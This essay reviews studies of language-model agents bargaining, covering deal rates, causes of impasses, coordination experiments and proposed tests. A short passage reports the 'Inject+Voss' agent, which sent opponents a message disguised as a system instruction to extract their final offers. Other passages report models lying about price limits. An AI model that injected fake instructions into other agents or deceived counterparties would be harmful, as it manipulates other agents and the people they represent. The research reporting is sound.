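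The models exaggerated, as the theory predicts. In one trial, an Opus 4.7 seller with a loaf of bread worth $1.32 to it claimed that it could not go below $2.30. The loaf was worth $2.64 to the buyer, and they traded at $2.30. The lie was less risky than it looks because every buyer of bread in the experiment had a value of at least $2.35. If the ranges of buyer and seller values had overlapped, the same claim could have prevented a worthwhile deal.

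However, the models were not playing the equilibrium strategies of bargaining theory. The less informed side usually got more of the surplus, although in theory a party that knows both values should do well against one that doesn't. When only the seller knew both values, Sonnet 4.6 buyers took about 70 per cent of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side moved too far towards the other side's ambitious opening offer.

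Training a model for profit produced many more failed deals. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as a seller that knew both values, facing an untrained buyer that knew only its own. They rewarded the seller for its share of the surplus and gave it nothing for no deal. One training method lowered the deal rate by 13 percentage points and another by 28, but both raised the seller's average profit, which looks like hard bargaining.

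Even so, the more aggressive seller seems to have pushed too hard. Its method lowered the deal rate by 28 points and raised prices more than the other method did, but it increased profit by only 18 per cent of the surplus, compared with 31 per cent for the other. Its average price was slightly above the buyer's value, so buyers lost money on average. The buyer should have refused many of these deals, so a higher deal rate would not have meant that it was bargaining better.

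In a separate experiment, one trained model played both roles. It generally closed fewer deals with itself than two untrained models did with each other, and in one condition the share of the available surplus captured fell from 90 to 83 per cent.

### Supply contracts and unnecessary delay

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested a richer bargaining problem in which a seller produces goods for $30 each and a buyer resells them for $60. They negotiate over the quantity and the total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers the two equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they don't agree. The prompts also specify how much each side's profit shrinks with every round.

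Only the buyer knows which level of demand to expect, but a deal is worthwhile at either level. The buyer can also reveal what it expects through the quantity it orders. For instance, a buyer that expects low demand can order slightly less than the ideal amount, which a buyer that expects high demand would find costly to imitate. In the equilibrium that Liang and Xu use as a benchmark, the parties always agree within two rounds, with an average of 1.25.

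Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played against themselves in 2,160 negotiations. They agreed 98.9 per cent of the time but took an average of 2.98 rounds. No failures were predicted, but 24 negotiations failed. Of these, 23 were in the weakest of three groups of models and none were in the strongest.

Liang and Xu write that negotiations with low-demand buyers "more often miscoordinate", but the failures look at least partly like errors by the models. The weakest models also accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of their negotiations, although their instructions forbade it. In one case, a buyer offered $2,400 for goods that it could expect to resell for about $2,161, and described the deal as slightly profitable. A model that makes this mistake could also reject a profitable offer, but Liang and Xu don't show that this caused the 24 failures.

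In 1,440 negotiations between leading models from different companies, every pair reached a deal. One would expect more failures if separately developed models had incompatible ways of bargaining. Communication seems to have helped a little. When models from the main experiment could exchange only numbers, the agreement rate fell from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent.

Delay was far more common than impasse, and it probably had more than one cause. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the talks lasted 0.43 rounds longer than when they swapped roles, and the seller earned $931 instead of $680. This suggests GPT-5.2 gained by holding out. But sellers that made the first offer proposed an average of 60.5 units, too few for a high-demand buyer and too many for a low-demand one. That mistake can't explain all of the delay, because talks the buyer opened took just as long.

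The models kept 66 per cent of the possible gains when delay was discounted at the rates in the prompts, compared with 96 per cent in the benchmark. The real loss from delay would usually be much smaller, since a round between two AI agents takes seconds. The models kept 95.4 per cent when delay was ignored. Failed deals accounted for about a quarter of the remaining loss, and most of the rest came from contracts for the wrong quantity.

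## How often AI negotiators fail to agree, and why

The language models that haggled over groceries and supply contracts almost always reached a deal. In other trials, between about two-thirds and nearly all of the negotiations ended in agreement. None of these trials isolates the cause of its impasses, but some give evidence against the simple explanation that agents fail to agree because they ask for too much.

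### What counts as a failed deal

A trial can record a failure to agree when the agents did reach a deal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports 30 free-form conversations with each of two models. The first count suggested a large difference between the models, partly because the software had missed some agreements. After an audit, the success rates were about 97 and 93 per cent, or 29 and 28 deals. Both models agreed every time when they had to follow a fixed format, but an improvement of one or two deals could easily be luck. In another task, three agents had to agree on a fair allocation and did so only 4.2 per cent of the time. The paper treats this as a failed experiment, not as evidence that three agents almost never agree.

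Agents may also be unable to make a valid offer. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, groups of three players traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. The researchers tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini but dropped them because they could not reliably propose valid trades. If the researchers had kept these models, the models' errors could have been mistaken for hard bargaining.

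A refusal in the same experiment was not an impasse, because each game allowed nine proposals and players who refused one trade could still make a better one later. The players were 216 people, two language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and Bayesian agents, programs that estimate the other players' valuations and propose the trade with the highest expected gain. Each kind of player traded only with its own kind.

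The Bayesian agents' proposals were often refused, but the agents still achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the largest possible total gain. In the version with three kinds of chip, people achieved 59 per cent and the more accepting language models up to 62 per cent. The Bayesian agents may have done better partly because they learn from refusals, which let them rule out some valuations before the next proposal. The language models probably lost more through cautious proposals than through failure to agree. With private valuations, no group could be expected to reach 100 per cent.

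### Ruthless agents and warm ones

In the largest trial, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025), people from dozens of countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then played each other in more than 180,000 negotiations. Some were sales in which only the price was negotiable, and others were contracts with several issues. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so any systematic difference between them came from their instructions.

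An earlier version of the paper covers about 120,000 of the negotiations. Its tables imply that 68 per cent of the price negotiations and 69 per cent of the contract negotiations ended in a deal. Even the agent with the best overall results reached a deal only 81 per cent of the time, which was one of the highest rates in the competition.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. In the price negotiations, their regression predicts a deal 55 per cent of the time for an agent with a warmth score of 0 and 72 per cent for one with a score of 95. Dominance made practically no difference, which suggests that impasses don't come simply from trying to get more. But the score describes the wording of the instructions, not the size of the demands, and an agent told to dominate may still back down when it has to.

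Warm agents earned slightly less per deal but more overall because they reached more deals. An agent whose warmth score was 50 points higher earned about 30 fewer points per completed deal, out of roughly 1,800, but 130 more per negotiation when failed negotiations were included. Some of this advantage may have nothing to do with warmth, because the cold agents included one instructed to "Be the worst negotiator possible", which scored zero on both traits.

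The most ruthless agent was "The Art of the Deal", with a dominance score of 100 and a warmth score of 0. Its instructions were to open with extreme demands, "never settle", double down when cornered, lie, and make personal attacks. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value because of its high impasse rate. MIT Sloan does not give the rate.

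MIT Sloan's explanation is that the other agents would not tolerate this agent's tactics. The agent may also have offered them nothing worth accepting. An agent that demands nearly everything and never concedes has in effect committed itself to that demand, so its counterpart loses little by leaving. If the counterpart instead gave up a profitable deal because of the insults, then it cared about something besides money, or acted as if it did, and the impasse was neither a mismatch of expectations nor a conflict over shares. The instructions combined extreme demands, stubbornness, lies and abuse, so the result doesn't show which of these drove the others away.

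Another MIT Sloan article reports that aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms but were more likely to cause an impasse. The regression suggests that their coldness contributed more to this than their dominance. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, said warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

Long conversations in the competition were also associated with impasses. A negotiation that is going well ends as soon as somebody accepts an offer, so this doesn't show that talking longer did any harm.

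### Opening high, then conceding

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, found that a very demanding opening offer could coincide with a high deal rate. They paired five models from 2025 in every combination of buyer and seller, including each model with itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, making 15,000 negotiations in total. The buyer valued the item more than the seller did in 400 cases, so a deal was worthwhile, while no price suited both in the other 200. The agents knew only their own values and had ten rounds to agree.

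The table covers the 10,000 negotiations in which a deal was worthwhile. The shares are averages over completed deals. DeepSeek's deal rates are calculated from Bergemann and colleagues' published combined scores.

| Model | Deal rate as seller | Share of surplus as seller | Deal rate as buyer | Share of surplus as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 77% | 98% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 73% | 97% | 45% |
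| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 58% | 94% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 58% | 86% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92% | 50% | 94% | 35% |

About 6 per cent of these negotiations failed. OpenAI's o3 took the largest share as both buyer and seller, and also closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up 55 per cent of its remaining profit per round.

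Suppose an item costs the seller $100. An o3 seller that followed these averages would open at $304 and then ask for about $192, $141 and $119. A seller that opened at $210 and conceded 43 per cent per round, the average for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would next ask for about $163, $136 and $120. After three concessions, the o3 seller would be asking for slightly less than the other seller, despite opening $94 higher.

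"The Art of the Deal" also opened high, but its instructions were never to settle. Willingness to concede could therefore explain why one high opener did well and the other did not. Among the sellers in the table, o3 conceded the fastest and closed the most deals, while Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded the slowest and closed the fewest, which fits this explanation.

The buyers do not fit this pattern. Among them, o3 conceded the slowest and closed the most deals, while Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the fastest and closed the fewest. Flash was the buyer in 272 of the roughly 610 failures, more than any other model. It had less to gain from each deal than other buyers did and still reached fewer deals.

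Bergemann and colleagues link Flash's low deal rate to walking away. Its negotiations as a buyer were the shortest, at 5.7 rounds on average, so it may have concluded too early that no deal was possible. It closed 80 per cent of deals when its value was in the second-lowest fifth, compared with 90 per cent in the highest fifth, where the surplus was usually larger and a price both sides could accept was easier to find. Leaving because no price seems workable is different from holding out for a larger share. It can also be the correct decision, because a third of the negotiations had no price both sides could accept. The ranges of possible buyer and seller values also overlapped, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem suggests that even ideal bargainers would have missed some worthwhile deals.

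The concession rates are weak evidence about impasses. Bergemann and colleagues calculated them only from completed deals, which leaves out every negotiation in which somebody held out until the end. Gemini 2.5 Flash might concede quickly in negotiations that end in a deal and hardly at all in the rest. The deal rate also doesn't distinguish between an agent that quits and a pair that runs out of rounds, although the pair might have agreed in an eleventh round.

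The two trials are also hard to compare because Vaccaro and colleagues gave one model many sets of instructions, while Bergemann and colleagues gave five models the same instructions. Those shared instructions recommended an aggressive opening and gradually smaller concessions. Neither trial held an agent's opening demand fixed and changed only its willingness to concede.

Bergemann and colleagues first trained small Qwen3 models to imitate another model's negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. They then rewarded the models for their results against GPT-4.1, which raised the deal rate but reversed part of the gain in share. They summarize the first stage as teaching the models to hold out for good terms and the second as teaching them to close the deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained a seller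 for profit. These results support the view that holding out for a larger share causes some impasses, but training can also change other habits, such as how quickly a model decides that a deal is impossible.

A high opening demand is also less risky when more rounds remain. In the $100 game, o3's first demand would probably have got it nothing. Over several rounds, it could try for most of the surplus and still lower a demand that was too high. It was competing with the buyer just as much, but its first guess about what the buyer would pay mattered less.

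In this tournament, when no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sellers facing o3 buyers sold at a loss 11.5 per cent of the time. Bergemann and colleagues attribute such losing deals to training that rewards models for being agreeable. Agreeableness would also make impasses rarer, so a high deal rate may partly reflect how little the models press for larger shares.

### A rigid opponent

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues studied a task closer to dividing $100. Nine versions of language models negotiated how to divide a set of items that the two sides valued differently. The other players included a rigid strategy called "Tough", which exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit and best balanced total gains with fairness.

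If Ben will never accept less than $90, Ann loses money by holding out for more than the remaining $10. But if he would eventually have accepted less, she loses money by giving in too soon. A model that gives in too soon may be exploitable even though it rarely reaches an impasse, so payoffs alone are a poor measure of how often bargaining fails.

Smithline and colleagues also treated each model as a strategy that a principal could choose, and looked for equilibria in those choices. This matters because a negotiator's success depends on its opponent. A Tough agent does well against agents that give way, but two Tough agents that want the same items may get nothing.

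### Knowing what the other side wants

If impasses come from ignorance about the other side, better information should prevent them. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a test called TERMS-Bench that can measure how much ignorance worsens an agent's results. A language model negotiates with a program and has to infer the program's hidden price limit, urgency and bargaining stance from its offers and messages. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 agents on the same 1,800 negotiations, including some in which no price suited both sides and the agent should have left without a deal.

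The leading models closed nearly every worthwhile deal but differed in how much of the surplus they took. Zhang and colleagues separate these two results because an agent's average gain doesn't show how often it fails to agree. An agent that always agrees and takes half the surplus earns as much on average as one that takes all of it but agrees only half the time.

Researchers locate an agent's weakness by comparing its results under three conditions. In the first, the agent has to infer the program's hidden traits by itself. In the second, it receives the exact odds that a perfect statistician would give to each possibility. In the third, it is told the traits. An agent that earns much more in the third condition was losing money because it didn't know the traits. If it still falls short of the best possible play, it is failing to use the information it has.

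The same comparison could show how many impasses ignorance causes, but models that agree nearly every time leave too few impasses to study. The test also simplifies the problem of predicting the other side, because the model faces a program that follows fixed rules, whereas Ann and Ben have to predict each other. TERMS-Bench therefore cannot reproduce an impasse in which each side gambles that the other is about to give way.

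*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found that models don't reliably benefit from knowing what the other side wants. Agents negotiated over several attributes of a deal, and some were told about the other side's preferences. Those agents described the preferences accurately early in their reasoning, but often made concessions without getting enough in return. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on what each side valued. Requiring agents to say what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual moves look more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

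This shows how models waste part of a surplus even when they agree. It is weaker evidence against the view that impasses are failures of coordination, because Ann can know what Ben wants without knowing what he will do. She already knows that he prefers $60 to $40, but not whether he will risk asking for $60.

One agent in the MIT competition, "Inject+Voss", did find out what its opponents planned to do. It sent them a message disguised as a system instruction, asking them to list three offers, from their opening to their best and final one, and promising that the answers would stay hidden. It then pressed for terms at least as good as those it had uncovered. Vaccaro and colleagues report that it claimed more value than any other agent, but its opponents rated the experience among the worst 4 per cent in the competition. The models and tasks in the two studies differ too much to compare directly,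 but the contrast suggests that a bargainer gains more from learning the other side's final offer than from learning its preferences.

### Whether better models bargain better

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) concluded in *LLM Rationalis?* that better models do not negotiate better, which would count against the explanation that deals fail because the models are not good enough yet. Four OpenAI models each played both sides of a house sale 100 times, with a minimum price of $225,000 for the seller and a maximum of $235,000 for the buyer. In the main test, people typically settled at $230,000, which splits the surplus evenly. The median for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini was $225,000, where the seller gains nothing, while the medians for o4-mini and GPT-4.1-nano were $226,300 and $228,500.

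Shah and colleagues' conclusion has a narrow basis because all four models they tested were small. Bergemann and colleagues found a clear advantage for the larger of two Google models from the same generation. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 45 per cent of the surplus as a buyer, compared with 24 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and also did better as a seller. But as a seller it closed 92 per cent of worthwhile deals, while Flash closed 95 per cent. A stronger model can therefore win a larger share without being better at avoiding an impasse.

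Shah and colleagues also found that details with no effect on the payoffs could change the price. They created six scenarios with different time pressures and alternatives, and ran each with and without a description of the house and recent sales nearby. GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $225,000 in every scenario without the description and between $230,000 and $233,800 with it, although the buyer's and seller's limits were the same. Extra facts had a similar effect in Schelling's tax problem.

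Two copies of one model are likely to respond to the same cue in the same way, which should help them agree, but different models may respond differently. With the description, GPT-4o-mini had a median price of $225,000 in every scenario, while GPT-4.1-nano was at or near $235,000. If a GPT-4o-mini buyer met a GPT-4.1-nano seller and each insisted on its usual price, they would fail to agree even though neither was trying to exploit the other. Shah and colleagues paired each model only with itself, so their experiment could not produce this failure. It may be rare in practice, because about 94 per cent of the worthwhile negotiations in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament led to a deal, and most of those paired different models.

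### Agents trading for real people

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a one-week market in which its Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and described what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. The agents then found trading partners and settled prices without consulting anyone. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that agents using Claude Opus 4.5 made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listings.

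Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 represented some people instead of Opus. People represented by Opus made about two more deals on average and got better prices. In one case, the same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. This is further evidence that stronger models win larger shares.

Whether an employee asked for a friendly or an aggressive style made little difference. Aggressive sellers got higher prices, but Anthropic attributed this to their higher opening prices. But instructions mattered a good deal in the MIT competition. The employees may have written milder instructions than the competitors did, and Claude models may also depart less from their usual style.

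An impasse rate can't be calculated from the market results. More than 300 listings in the main run did not sell, but an unsold item may have attracted no buyer, or only buyers who valued it less than its owner did. Even a seller who turned down a good offer may have been right to wait for a better one, because they could still sell the item later.

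## Tests that separate the two readings

The record of a failed negotiation rarely shows why it failed. Two demands of $60 look the same whether the parties misjudged each other, randomised their demands or were bound by commitments.

A longer conversation may not help separate the two readings, because bargainers have reasons to mislead, as the model selling bread did. If a tester can read an AI agent's private reasoning, that reasoning is better evidence than the agent's messages, but an agent can write down one reason and act on another.

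A transcript alone can't show what caused an impasse, because it doesn't show what would have happened under other conditions. To find the cause, a tester has to run many negotiations, change one condition and compare the impasse rates. This is easier with AI agents than with people, because a tester can rerun the same agents with the same instructions and no memory of the last attempt. But current agents usually agree, so the tester needs either a harder game or a large sample. If 2 per cent of negotiations fail and a change halves that rate, 1,000 negotiations under each condition would produce about 20 failures without the change and 10 with it.

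### Six changes and their predicted effects

| Change | If the parties failed to match strategies | If they were competing for the larger share |
|---|---|---|
| Add a coin toss or suggestion both can see | Impasses nearly disappear | The party it disfavours often ignores it |
| Shrink the gap between the shares | Little change | Impasses become rarer |
| Reveal both sides' payoffs | Impasses become rarer if the payoffs point to one split | Little change, or more impasses |
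| Pair copies of one agent, then different agents | Copies agree more often | Little difference |
| Reward each agent for the total instead of its share | Impasses continue | Impasses disappear |
| Allow a second try after an impasse | Most pairs agree | Many pairs repeat their demands |

These predictions are rough because some impasses occur only when both causes are present, as in the game with shares of $10 and $90. If a coin flip prevents the impasses, rivalry may still have been necessary for them. Likewise, the lack of a shared signal may have been necessary even if a smaller gap between the shares prevents them.

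Making the shares more equal is different from lowering the stakes. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the stakes in games where players had to match their choices. Larger stakes helped players coordinate when both earned the same amount, but made no difference when one earned more than the other. Replacing shares of $60 and $40 with $6 and $4 lowers the stakes but keeps the same 60–40 split. Shares of $51 and $49 would be a better comparison, because they narrow the gap while keeping the total at $100.

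Revealing the payoffs mainly tests for private information. It could have saved the sale between the seller who valued the bicycle at $40 and the buyer who valued it at $60. But it also shows the parties which deals they disagree about, which can do harm if they didn't already know.

If Ann and Ben were each paid their combined earnings, they would be in nearly the same position as the two drivers. Every split of the $100 would be equally good for both, but their demands would still have to be compatible. If they kept reaching an impasse, rivalry could not be the cause. If they no longer did, rivalry was necessary for the earlier impasses, though the lack of a shared cue may have been necessary too.

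On a second try, each party has the information it lacked on the first. Ann knows that Ben asked for $60, so she can ask for $40. Ben may reason the same way, in which case they both ask for $40 and leave $20 unclaimed. But if each is trying to outlast the other, as in Fearon's war of attrition, both have a reason to ask for $60 again. The tester should not announce the second try in advance, because parties who expect one have less to lose from a high first demand.

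### A one-dollar difference

The best-known test of this kind varies only the gap between the players' payoffs. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked people to imagine playing a game with a University of Chicago student. Each player would go to either the Sears Tower or the AT&T Building across the street, and they would earn money only if they chose the same building.

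When matching on either building paid each player $100, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. Two people drawn at random from this group would match 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so the names of the buildings were enough to coordinate most pairs.

Crawford and colleagues then kept the names and made the payoffs slightly unequal. If both players chose the Sears Tower, one got $100 and the other $101, and if both chose the AT&T Building, they got the reverse. Only 60 per cent of 99 people now chose the Sears Tower. If equal numbers played each role, random pairs would have matched at most 52 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins. Another version used $100 and $110.

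These sums were hypothetical, but the experiment by Crawford and colleagues also included a game with real money. The two players each chose X or Y, for stakes of either $5 each or $5 for one and $6 for the other.

An extra $1 is a weak motive for risking $100, so it should affect a player's choice only if the other player seems almost equally likely to choose either building. The result may therefore be weaker evidence for the conflict reading than it looks, even though the researchers changed only the payoffs.

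Suppose Ann would earn $101 at the AT&T Building and Ben would earn $101 at the Sears Tower. If Ann thinks there is at least a 51 per cent chance that Ben will go where he earns more, she does better by joining him at the Sears Tower. If Ben reasons the same way about her, he goes to the AT&T Building, and both get nothing because each has deferred to the other. If Ben thinks one step further and expects Ann to defer, he goes to the Sears Tower and they meet.

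Crawford and colleagues explain their results with a model of this type, called level-k reasoning, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern in a later experiment. In one game, where the payoffs differed by only £1, 42 per cent of the players who claimed a single item claimed the one that was worth more to them. Most of them chose the smaller amount, so greed can't explain why their claims didn't match.

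### Conflict or a lost cue

The dollar made the players prefer different outcomes, and it also gave them something to think about besides the names of the buildings. A test that separates these effects needs a game in which the payoffs compete with the obvious cue but the players still want the same outcome.

In one such game, run by Isoni and colleagues, two players saw two discs, one closer to each of them. Each claimed discs without consulting the other, and both got nothing if they claimed the same disc. When each disc was worth £10 to either player, most people claimed the closer one, and the expected rate of successful coordination was 80 per cent. The table gives the rate when the discs differed in value, with one disc still closer to each player.

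| | £10 and £11 | £5 and £16 |
|---|---|---|
| **One player must take the smaller amount** | 58% | 52% |
| **Both earn more by taking the far disc** | 56% | 73% |
| **Neither player can see the values** | 64% | 62% |

Players in the second row had no conflict of interest, but when the amounts differed by £1, they coordinated about as poorly as players in the first row. Some second-row players chose by distance and others by money. Losing an undisputed cue can therefore reduce coordination as much as a small conflict over shares.

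The result was different when the payoffs were further apart, at £5 and £16. Players who both gained from the far disc coordinated 73 per cent of the time, because the better outcome was obvious, while players with conflicting interests coordinated only 52 per cent of the time. The 21-point difference is reasonable evidence that conflict itself causes coordination failures when the payoff gap is wide.

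Players in the bottom row couldn't pursue the larger amount, because they didn't know which disc it was on. They did better than players who could see that their interests conflicted, so revealing the payoffs would have made an impasse more likely.

People may reason differently as soon as their payoffs differ. Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, gave players an incentive to explain their choices to a teammate. When payoffs were equal, many explanations involved team reasoning (asking what the pair should do). When payoffs were unequal, players tried to outguess each other, and their choices often failed to match.

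A new cue can restore some of the agreement. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Faillo and colleagues with three possible deals, two of which paid 10 to one player and 9 to the other. 69 per cent of players chose the third deal when it paid 9 to each, but only 5.6 per cent did when it paid 9 and 8. The conflict over the first two deals was the same in both versions, but only the equal deal gave players an obvious way to avoid it.

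The skyscraper result therefore fits neither reading by itself. Without the small conflict, most pairs would have met at the Sears Tower. But the conflict seems to have disrupted coordination by weakening a shared cue, not by making anyone willing to risk disagreement over a dollar.

### Predicting the other player first

The best-known version of this test for language models is now old. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play many simple games for ten rounds each. One was the battle of the sexes, in which, as in the concert game, both players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. People who play it repeatedly often take turns.

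GPT-4 did badly against a simple program that began with GPT-4's favourite option and switched options every round. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite, so the two matched only about half the time. Changing the names and order of the options made no difference. When Akata and colleagues changed the payoffs, GPT-4 kept choosing its new favourite.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round on, or from the third when it was an outside observer of the same game. When they had it make a prediction before each choice, it began taking turns in the sixth round.

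Asking GPT-4 for a prediction didn't change the payoffs or tell it anything new, so the conflict of interest can't fully explain the earlier failures. A stubborn bargainer might keep choosing its favourite to teach the other side to give in, but being asked for a prediction would give it no reason to stop. The usual coordination argument doesn't quite fit either, because GPT-4's expectations were correct but it failed to act on them.

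The design may have contributed to this failure. The models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so they couldn't reason in writing before they chose. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the predict-first prompt significantly improved coordination and made human participants more likely to believe they were playing with another person.

No exact rerun with 2026 models seems to be available. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes the battle of the sexes, with payoffs of 10 and 7, in its tests of several companies' models. It also has a version that swaps which option favours which player, so a tester can tell whether a model prefers the larger payoff or a particular label.

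The closest available test has a single round and no communication. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 13 models with a copy of itself and told each copy that it was playing against the same model. A score of 1 means the best possible joint result, 0 means no better than the mixed equilibrium, and −1 means the worst possible result.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the battle of the sexes. In a game where matching pays one player 3 and the other 2, a score of 0.5 would mean that two copies of the model matched about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for players who randomise in equilibrium. Gemma 4 e4B, a small Google model, scored −0.88, so its copies almost always failed to match.

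This result complicates the comparison between copies and different agents. Two copies that both follow the rule "choose whatever gives me more" will fail to coordinate every time. Sinishaw and colleagues found that thinking alike helped copies when both players wanted the same outcome, but could hurt when the players had to take different roles. Stastny and colleagues' agents, by contrast, did well with the partners they had trained with and badly with others. Copies that fail more often than different agents therefore aren't necessarily greedier.

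*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two of OpenAI's open models on a game like the one with the discs. The larger model coordinated better than the smaller one, and the same trend appeared when prompts told the models to be greedy or cooperative. The ability to match another player therefore seems to matter even when the instructions fix the agent's motive. More reasoning didn't improve the payoffs.

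### Testing two changes together

A tester can learn more by combining two changes than by making each alone. The invented figures below show how often two agents reach an impasse with and without a coordination aid, such as a coin both can see, and with high or low stakes. Stakes here means the size of the gap between the shares, not the size of the total.

| | No coordination aid | Coordination aid |
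|---|---|---|
| **High stakes** | 30% | 10% |
| **Low stakes** | 5% | 2% |

The aid alone lowers the impasse rate by 20 percentage points, low stakes alone lower it by 25, and the two together lower it by 28, from 30 percent to 2 percent. The separate reductions add up to 45 points, more than the initial 30, so some of the impasses must be ones that either change would remove on its own.

The difference between 45 and 28 is 17 points. If neither change causes new impasses, and no impasse requires both changes to prevent it, the original 30 points divide as follows:

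- Only the aid would prevent 3 points.
- Only low stakes would prevent 8 points.
- Either change alone would prevent 17 points.
- Neither would prevent the remaining 2 points.

The tester can't assign the 17 points to one cause, because they go to whichever change she makes first. If she adds the aid first, she credits 20 points to the aid and 8 to low stakes. If she lowers the stakes first, she credits 25 points to low stakes and 3 to the aid. Averaging the two orders gives 11.5 points to the aid and 16.5 to low stakes, but this is a convention and doesn't measure how much each cause contributed.

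Small samples would make even these figures doubtful. With 100 negotiations in each cell, the bottom row would have five impasses in one cell and two in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### When people refuse the aid

A real experiment, reported in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* (Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2018), produced a different pattern. The 288 participants, in Istanbul, were paired, and each chose A or B. If the two chose different letters, the one who chose A got the larger payoff. If they chose the same letter, both got nothing. In some rounds, a computer suggested A to one player at random and B to the other, and both knew how the suggestions were made.

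The table compares two games with the same total payoff of 14. The impasse rates follow from how often players chose each letter, assuming partners chose independently.

| | No suggestion | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs of 13 and 1** | 70% | 58% |
| **Payoffs of 10 and 4** | 57% | 35% |

The suggestion alone lowers the rate by about 12 points and the smaller gap alone by about 13, but together they lower it by about 35. Roughly 10 points of that drop occur only when both changes are made. Each change made the other more effective here, unlike in the invented example, where their effects largely overlapped.

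Players often ignored suggestions that put them at a disadvantage. They followed a suggestion to choose B 84 per cent of the time when the payoffs were 10 and 7, but only 41 per cent of the time when they were 13 and 1. Most players followed a suggestion to choose A in every game. When they could decide whether to receive suggestions, they asked for them 78 per cent of the time, and the payoffs made no clear difference to how often they asked. People may want an impartial way to decide and still reject the result when it puts them at a disadvantage.

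Anbarcı and colleagues conclude that some players knowingly gave up a small payoff because they disliked the inequality. At payoffs of 13 and 1, however, money could also explain why players ignored the suggestion to choose B. Players who followed it got 1 whenever the other player chose A, which happened about 92 per cent of the time, so they averaged 0.92. Players who ignored it got 13 in the other 8 per cent of cases, averaging slightly more, about 1.08.

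This explanation doesn't work at payoffs of 10 and 4. Following the suggestion earned an average of about 3.80, compared with about 0.60 for ignoring it, yet a third of the players told to choose B chose A. They may have disliked the result, misjudged the other player or made a mistake.

A test that combines an aid with a smaller gap can't distinguish agents that are competing for the larger share from agents that would rather get nothing than accept 1 while the other side gets 13. If agents of the second kind reject the aid, a tester might wrongly conclude that they were competing for the larger share. To identify them, the tester could offer each agent a choice between nothing and a deal that gives it 1 and the other side 13. An agent that refuses this deal can't be hoping that the other side will give way, and it can't have misjudged what the other side will do.

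## Remedies for each reading

If Ann and Ben reach an impasse because they can't settle on one of several good deals, they need something that leads both to the same one. They could adopt a rule for dividing the money, follow a coin toss that both can see, or accept a mediator's proposal.

### Agreeing on a rule

Suppose Ann and Ben can share 120 hours on a machine that neither may use without the other's consent. Ann earns $1 an hour with it. Ben earns 50 cents an hour and has only 80 hours of work for it. They can't pay each other. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions each divide the hours differently. The egalitarian solution makes the two gains equal and as large as possible. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each party gets 60 per cent of the most it could gain, so Ann gets $72 of a possible $120 and Ben gets $24 of a possible $40.

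| Solution | Ann's hours | Ben's hours | Ann's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 60 | 60 | $60 | $30 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 72 | 48 | $72 | $24 |
| Egalitarian | 40 | 80 | $40 | $40 |

Ann does best under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Ben under the egalitarian one. If each insists on their preferred rule, they ask for 72 and 80 hours, or 152 in total, and the machine stands idle. They are now arguing about rules instead of hours, but the same money is at stake.

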